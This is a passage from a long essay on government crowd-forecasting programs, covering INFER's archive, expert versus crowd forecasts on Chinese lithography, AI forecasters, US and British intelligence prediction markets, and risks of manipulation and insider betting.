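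Adams's advice conflicts with what the unnamed government client wanted. Officials worry most about rare disasters, but when a crowd raises its estimate of a disaster's chance from 1% to 2%, the estimate doubles without giving anyone an obvious reason to act. Testing whether the crowd can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance would also take hundreds of questions about rare disasters.

### What the archive shows

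Over seven seasons, counting Foretell's, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales. The program published 409 questions and scored 298. Foretell already had more than 2,000 forecasters when it became INFER, so perhaps 1,400 more joined over the next four years. Activity seems to have stayed roughly level. Forecasters made 32,565 forecasts in 2024, about 13% more than the seven-season average, which includes a shortened final season.

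The archive's leaderboards rank forecasters by relative Brier score, which measures how well they did against the crowd but not how accurate the crowd was. Checking that would require going through the pages for the 298 scored questions, which record the crowd's final forecast and the outcome. Two questions about semiconductors show how much the crowd's accuracy could vary.

The first question, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative inherited from Foretell, was about the dollar value of US chip exports to China in the first half of 2021, divided into five ranges. When forecasting closed on 1 March 2021, the crowd thought $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion was most likely, at 34%. It gave only 11% to the correct range, which was the highest, above $5.7 billion. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, this forecast scores 1.02, worse than the 0.80 from giving each range 20%.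 Foretell's crowd had also been too pessimistic about total US-China trade in 2020.

The second question, *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* (2026), was among the program's last. ASML is the Dutch company that makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. The crowd gave a 76% chance to €2.4 billion or more, which was correct, and scored 0.11. But forecasting stayed open until 1 April, the day after the quarter ended, and the company had earned €2.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Investors also follow ASML's profits closely, so an official could have found a good estimate elsewhere.

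Few people answered either question. The one on chip exports drew 79 forecasts from 62 people, so most of them forecast only once. The ASML question drew 61 forecasts from 27 people. The platform averaged about 490 forecasts per question, if the archive counts them the same way. This suggests that specialised technology questions attracted few forecasters, though two questions can't represent all 298.

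The program also shifted away from technology. After the name change, the RAND Forecasting Initiative listed 31 questions under international diplomacy and 18 on Iran, compared with 4 on AI, 2 on microelectronics and 14 on science and technology in general.

One result from the Good Judgment Project did carry over to INFER, whose best forecasters consistently beat the crowd in 2024. INFER paid these forecasters, called Pros, up to a few hundred dollars a month. By 2024 there were 50 of them, and they concentrated on topics that mattered to the program's clients. Some of their advantage may have come from the extra time they spent on assigned topics, which would be a good reason to pay them.

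### Experts and the crowd on Chinese lithography

RAND also compared the crowd with subject experts, as CSET had planned to do. The topic was lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. US export controls target lithography machines, and Ying Yi Dang, a RAND fellow, wanted to know whether China could build its own.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative put two of Dang's questions to its crowd in 2024. The first was whether, before 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce an advanced type of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. The second was about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which make the most advanced chips, with a threshold of 90 wafers an hour and a deadline of 2030. Forecasting closed on 30 November 2024. The initiative decided in advance not to score either question, because Dang's project needed a longer horizon than usual.

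For comparison, RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. RAND published the results in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary, the two groups identified similar factors, but the Delphi group was slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had.

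This is weak evidence for preferring experts. The 2030 deadline was still more than three years away, so the difference in accuracy presumably comes from the DUV question alone. If no machine appeared in time, whichever group gave the lower probability would score better, even if its reasoning was worse. The similar lists of factors may be more useful, since they suggest that a crowd of outsiders can find most of the ones a panel of specialists would raise.

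In an outside assessment, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) called the initiative's forecasts useful, but sensitive to wording and short on detailed reasoning and data. They argue that forecasts should focus on large-scale commercial use, which is far harder to achieve than a working machine. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use them in commercial production until 2019. Low and colleagues use ASML's history to set starting estimates of the mid-2030s for Chinese DUV machines and the late 2030s for EUV. The initiative's questions were about machines "capable of" high-volume manufacturing, so they could have resolved Yes years before China made many chips with such machines.

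### Why good forecasts may change little

Eli Lifland, who forecast on Foretell and other platforms, argued before the handover that crowd forecasts had rarely influenced important decisions. He thought they could do so only if someone wrote questions whose answers would affect a decision, the forecasts were accurate and trustworthy enough, and decision-makers were willing to use them.

Lifland doubted that unwilling decision-makers, whom many people blame, were the main obstacle to forecasts being used, at least among the effective altruist organisations he knew. He had seen some that wanted forecasts and didn't get useful ones. Many questions only required forecasters to extend a trend, while others needed so much expertise that nobody could answer them well without writing a report first. He recommended finding two people who disagree about a big issue and asking about the nearest event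 on which their expectations differ. A related idea was to break a big question into smaller ones to find where people disagree, which he noted Foretell had done in its study of the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

Lifland also blamed the scoring, because leaderboards usually give every question about the same weight, which rewards spending a little time on many of them. He had done this himself for several months on Metaculus, and later thought he should have studied a few important questions in depth. Competition also discouraged him from explaining his forecasts, since other people moved towards his estimate when he did. He did know of a few apparent successes, including COVID-19 forecasts that local officials in El Paso reportedly found useful.

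Neither Siegel nor INFER is known to have replied to Lifland, but INFER's design addressed much of his criticism. Officials were to define the questions, Pros were paid to work on assigned topics, and 43% of forecasters in 2024 belonged to teams, which gave them some reason to share what they knew. Forecasters wrote an impressive nine or so rationales for every ten forecasts, but a rationale can be a single line, and Low and colleagues still found the reasoning thin.

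Lifland's first condition is the hardest to check from outside. An official can call a topic a priority without knowing what a given forecast would change. Before each question opened, INFER could have asked its clients how their actions would differ if the forecast were 20% or 60%, then published some of the answers once secrecy allowed. Without something like this, outsiders can tell from the public record that officials received forecasts, but not whether they needed them.

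### AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the institute concluded that the best AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

Metaculus found much the same in its own tournaments. In spring 2026, it ran 173 bots on 297 scored questions, and its professional forecasters beat the bots only slightly, after leading by a large margin in earlier tournaments. By Metaculus's count, seven of the ten best bot makers that spring were hobbyists working outside the big laboratories.

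The spring tournament lasted just over three months and scored nearly the same number of questions as Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative did in seven seasons. An organisation that only wants probabilities for a long list of public questions now has little reason to recruit thousands of volunteers.

Siegel's original case for crowd forecasting is less vulnerable to competition from AI. The energy company's lieutenants knew their project was in trouble and hid it, and an AI system without access to what they knew couldn't have reported it. This argument is strong for a company's internal forecasts and might have held for INFER's classified sites, but it is much weaker for a public website where most people rely on the same news and data that a bot can read.

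No statement by Siegel on AI risk or timelines has turned up, nor one by him or Cultivate on how to combine human forecasters with AI. In its last years, the platform offered AI summaries of the crowd's rationales, which Adams liked, and Matveyenko used RAND's chatbot to help write code for his statistical models.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, tested a closer partnership by giving people one of two AI assistants. One was designed to give good forecasting advice, and the other to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events had happened before. AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate. Now that AI matches the best human forecasters, the more useful experiment for a platform like Siegel's would measure how much a crowd improves the AI's forecast.

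## Intelligence agencies and governments: who adopts crowd forecasting and who resists

Intelligence agencies ought to be good customers for crowd forecasting because their staff know things that no outsider can look up, and an analyst in one agency may never hear what a colleague in another suspects. The United States ran a prediction market for intelligence staff for about ten years, and Britain later ran an opinion pool for a wider group of officials. Both platforms, now closed, used software from Siegel's companies.

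### An American market and a British pool

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified US government network. IARPA launched it with the analytic standards office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. People traded shares in events such as a North Korean nuclear test. They used play money to avoid conflicts of interest, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

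For years Siegel would not discuss his part in this. IARPA officials had approached Inkling early on through the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. When Washingtonian asked him about the intelligence work in 2015, he said, "I can't confirm that it's even happening." In *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, a 2026 interview with Siegel, Ingber reports that Cultivate Labs wrote software for the market. Cultivate didn't exist in 2010, so Inkling presumably wrote the earliest version.

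No agency took over the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside their research mandate. Funding ran out in 2020.

Britain launched Cosmic Bazaar that April. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which leads work on British analysts' methods and standards, ran it on Cultivate's software. Siegel told Ingber that the name came up over beers at an Indian restaurant. The first-year figures below come from The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), and the later total comes from Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022).

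| | US market | Cosmic Bazaar |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Play-money trading | Stated probabilities |
| Network | Classified | Unclassified |
| Who took part | Government staff and contractors with top-secret clearance | Officials from 41 British departments and several allied countries |
| Forecasters | About 4,300 | 1,300 by April 2021, of whom about 200 were regulars |
| Forecasts | About 190,000 | More than 10,000 by April 2021; 19,000 by November 2021 |

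Cosmic Bazaar had 30 to 40 questions open at a time, on subjects from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to Arctic sea ice. Forecasters could use only public information, which meant they could log in from home or abroad. They were anonymous, so a junior data scientist could contradict an ambassador. The site ranked them by accuracy, and the prizes were virtual badges and branded notebooks. Participation was still growing in 2021, with about 9,000 forecasts in the seven months after April, compared with 10,000 in the whole first year.

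The best public example of Cosmic Bazaar's influence is a question about Mozambique in October 2020. The answers suggested that jihadist activity was a greater risk than officials had thought, and others in government then looked more closely. The Economist also reported that the platform's insights were "trickling into" policy teams working on COVID-19 and counter-terrorism. This evidence is thin and comes mostly from officials. A former intelligence officer, writing in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, noted that the results were not public and thought it too early to judge their impact.

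Ingber reports that Cosmic Bazaar has ended, but gives no date or reason. Its work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. A think tank could admit foreign forecasters more easily than a government, but it would be further from the analysts who are supposed to use the results.

### How accurate was the American market?

Samotin and colleagues are puzzled by the neglect of the US prediction market because they believe its forecasts were better than those in ordinary intelligence reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, re-examined the main evidence for this belief and found it much weaker than it looked.

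The original researchers turned statements in intelligence reports into 99 forecasting questions and posted them on the market. The reports mostly used words such as "likely", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. The analysts also gave their own forecasts, before and after reading. Mandel calculated these average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1:

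| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| What analysts thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Analysts' own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Analysts' own forecast after reading | 0.150 |

The market clearly beat the forecasts that analysts extracted from the reports. But individual analysts did about as well as the market, and after reading the reports they may have done better (p = 0.09). Their readings of the reports also correlated strongly with their prior views, so the 0.252 figure may partly reflect how hard it is to turn prose into a number. Mandel concluded that the study could neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for the market.

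According to Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, its forecasters beat the classified market by 25% to 30% without access to secrets. At least on the questions the two had in common, choosing good forecasters and pooling their answers well seems to have improved accuracy more than access to classified information did, so analysts who ignored the market were not obviously making a mistake.

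### Why analysts ignored it

Siegel has explained resistance to crowd forecasting in two ways. In 2015 he blamed a culture, common to government and companies, in which nobody wants to hear bad news. In 2021 he put more weight on the relationship between forecasters and decision-makers, telling The Economist, "You need to put a story together alongside the numbers." Managers who don't want bad news would probably try to block a platform or shut it down, while those who don't trust the forecasts may let it run for years and never look at it. What happened to the US market is closer to the second case.

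Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew of the US market or the IARPA forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. They ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and the median interviewee had spent 12 years in government. The researchers drew five hypotheses from earlier scholarship and recorded which ones each person's answers supported. Most people's answers supported more than one.

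| Hypothesis | What it means | Interviewees citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Lack of interest | Decision-makers didn't find numerical probabilities useful | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy | People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Ease of use | The platforms took too much time or effort | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | People didn't trust a method they couldn't follow | 8% |

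The top three amount to 15, 14 and 12 people, so their order means little, but the gap between them and the bottom two is large enough to take seriously.

Some of the answers about bureaucracy support Siegel's early view. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about a system that recorded when they had been wrong. These officials would be protecting their own records, whereas the problem Siegel described was people hiding a failing project from their bosses. Others said the obstacle was that no agency had the job of getting analysts across the government to use new tools.

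Siegel's later point about stories fits the categories less neatly. Only two people cited transparency. A third said readers struggled with a probability when they couldn't see the reasoning behind it, but the researchers discuss that answer under lack of interest.

As a result, analysts hardly ever cited the forecasts. Samotin and colleagues estimate that about two finished intelligence products a year did so. Their only stated basis is one interviewee's estimate of 10 to 20 citations over the market's lifetime, so two a year is the top of the range. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be tiny for a market with 190,000 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use forecasts from opinion pools in finished reports.

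A more basic weakness of the study lies in its key question and its choice of interviewees. The question was how to make sure that new forecasting initiatives "get past the R&D stage and become more permanent programs". Because this question is about a remedy, people who answer it will naturally talk about sponsors, budgets and mandates. The researchers also found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects. Horowitz directed Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy centre that had supported a new government platform. People with these connections are more likely to ask why officials failed to use the forecasts than whether the forecasts were useful.

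### Were the forecasts worth using?

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, makes this objection in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, where he calls the emphasis on Samotin and colleagues' three barriers "self-serving on the part of the forecasting community". Enthusiastic leaders often ask him about starting a platform, and he nearly always advises against it.

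His main argument is that a platform has to keep its players happy. This pulls it towards precise questions, such as whether a North Korean missile will fly more than 900 miles, and away from its leaders' broader worries about North Korea. People can also only write questions about risks that someone has already noticed, so a platform may miss the surprises that leaders most want to hear about. Story adds that most people don't enjoy forecasting, and that running a platform normally costs at least six figures.

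Several of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed agreed with him. One said that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The researchers counted such answers as lack of interest, which makes it sound as if the customers are at fault, though the problem could equally be with the tools.

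Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) reached a similar verdict on companies in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*. They wrote the report for Upstart, an AI lending firm that was considering a prediction market, and advised against an internal one except in limited cases. They judged forecasts by their value of information, so greater accuracy mattered little unless it changed a decision. They were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than of why, but they listed clumsy software, uninformative questions and social disruption among the likely causes.

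Their history of corporate markets also casts doubt on the remedy that Samotin and colleagues' interviewees liked best, finding a powerful "champion". Google's prediction market had powerful supporters but stopped after its main advocates left the company. Google later started another, so a champion can evidently get a market started, but to last, a market needs users who would complain if it disappeared.

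One reasonable reply to the sceptics, from Yagudin and colleagues, is that a market might improve decisions by 20% without anyone noticing and still lose its funding. The Mozambique question also shows that a platform can draw attention to a neglected risk, although someone first had to think of asking it. Story himself makes exceptions for organisations that want to identify skilled forecasters and for subjects people have strong reasons to lie about. Cosmic Bazaar was partly meant to find such forecasters, and Siegel founded Inkling with something very like the second exception in mind.

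On balance, the sceptics' diagnosis explains more. Bureaucracy can explain why few analysts cited the US market, but not why senior officials, who could have demanded the forecasts, apparently didn't miss them. A proper test would need a platform with strong official backing and questions chosen around real decisions. Cosmic Bazaar had the backing of the office that led British analysis, but too little is known about its questions or its closure to settle the matter.

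### Perry World House's plan

Ciocca and colleagues wrote their roadmap for Perry World House in 2022, when US officials were planning a new platform. They made six proposals:

- Give probabilities as percentages.
- Run both a classified and an unclassified platform, perhaps open to allies.
- Put them in a central office, such as that of the Director of National Intelligence.
- Pool forecasts instead of running a market.
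- Explain who made each forecast and why.
- Write the use of forecasts into the rules for intelligence analysis.

The case for percentages is strong because, under the agencies' own standards, "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80%. Two officials can agree that a war is likely while disagreeing considerably about the risk, and they would discover this if they gave percentages. Percentages would have this benefit even if the forecasts weren't especially accurate or didn't come from a crowd.

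The last proposal, requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, is more contentious. One opponent feared it would just encourage "checking a box". Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of their interviewees supported such a requirement. Ciocca and colleagues report that nearly all of theirs wanted analysts to explain disagreements, but some worried about making the forecasts compulsory. The two publications share an author and several almost identical quotations, so they probably draw on many of the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent support.

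Most of the six proposals would show forecasts to more people without making the forecasts more relevant. Ciocca and colleagues address relevance elsewhere by suggesting that policymakers submit questions and editors then make them precise. INFER adopted a very similar idea, and RAND's version of the program has since closed.

On average, the interviewees gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The question didn't define "adopt", and the government had already run a prediction market for a decade, so it was unclear what would count as adoption.

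### RANGE, Glimt and other European platforms

Siegel told The Economist in 2021 that the Czech Republic was using Cultivate's platform for public tournaments involving several government agencies. He said another European government, which he didn't name, had run a classified version.

In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a think tank, has a forecasting platform that supports governments in the European Union. The process starts with workshops in which officials discuss a strategic question. Siegel attended one where intelligence officers considered the future of NATO on Europe's eastern flank. The participants identified indicators of how the situation was developing, and some of these became questions on the forecasting site. This is close to Cultivate's issue decomposition, with the future users doing much of the decomposition themselves.

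The workshops are a sensible answer to Story's complaint, because officials who have spent a day choosing indicators should at least know why the questions matter. The officials may also find the discussion more valuable than the forecasts. Neither Siegel nor Bertelsmann has publicly named a decision that changed because of the forecasts.

The Bertelsmann Foundation's podcast episode *Intro to crowdsourced forecasting* invited listeners to make forecasts on a site called RANGE. The guests were Siegel and Warren Hatch of the forecasting company Good Judgment. The series was about relations between Europe and the United States.

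Sweden's Glimt has a more urgent purpose. Ukrainian officials supply questions, and members of the public forecast the answers. The site is a project of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, though Ingber attributes it to the Swedish parliament. Siegel, who sells forecasting platforms, says some of Ukraine's open-source analysis uses the results, but his statement is the only evidence of this. If he is right, Glimt has a user who asked for the forecasts and is under pressure to act, which many of these platforms lacked.

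### Manipulation and betting on secrets

Siegel told Ingber that Russia was almost certainly trying to corrupt Glimt's results. He gave no example in the published part of the interview, but Russia has an obvious motive, since Ukrainian analysts may read the answers, and it has the means, since anyone can contribute.

Suppose 200 honest forecasters put the chance of an attack at 30% on average, and a hostile government adds 50 fake accounts that all forecast 90%. The simple average rises to 42%. Giving more weight to people with good records would reduce the effect, because new accounts have no record. But a patient adversary could build good records on unimportant questions, then lie about the one that mattered. Checking identities would help more, but would discourage some honest volunteers.

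The US market and Cosmic Bazaar avoided most of this danger by admitting only approved people. The US market let intelligence officers trade on classified knowledge, which was a large part of its purpose, and kept the prices on a classified network. Cosmic Bazaar told forecasters to use public information, so they could work from anywhere.

Polymarket, where people bet real money on public events, creates a different problem because people could use classified information to bet. On 23 April 2026 the US Justice Department charged an Army special operations soldier with doing so on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The soldier had taken part in the raid, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Congressman Vindman. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets* puts the alleged profit at more than $409,000. It also reports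 that Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with betting on the timing of strikes on Iran.

On the US market, traders who used secret information earned points and a place on a leaderboard, and their trades helped colleagues with the same clearance. On Polymarket, such a trade can earn a fortune at the expense of whoever takes the other side. It can also warn an enemy, because the people about to be raided can see a sudden jump in the odds of a raid.

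Real money might make prediction markets somewhat more accurate. The Lowy Institute cites analysis showing that it improves markets on subjects other than sport, though earlier tests found that play money worked well. The institute still considers real money out of the question for analysts inside an agency. An officer who could profit from a secret would have a reason to keep it from colleagues until after placing a bet, which is the opposite of what an agency wants from a forecasting platform.
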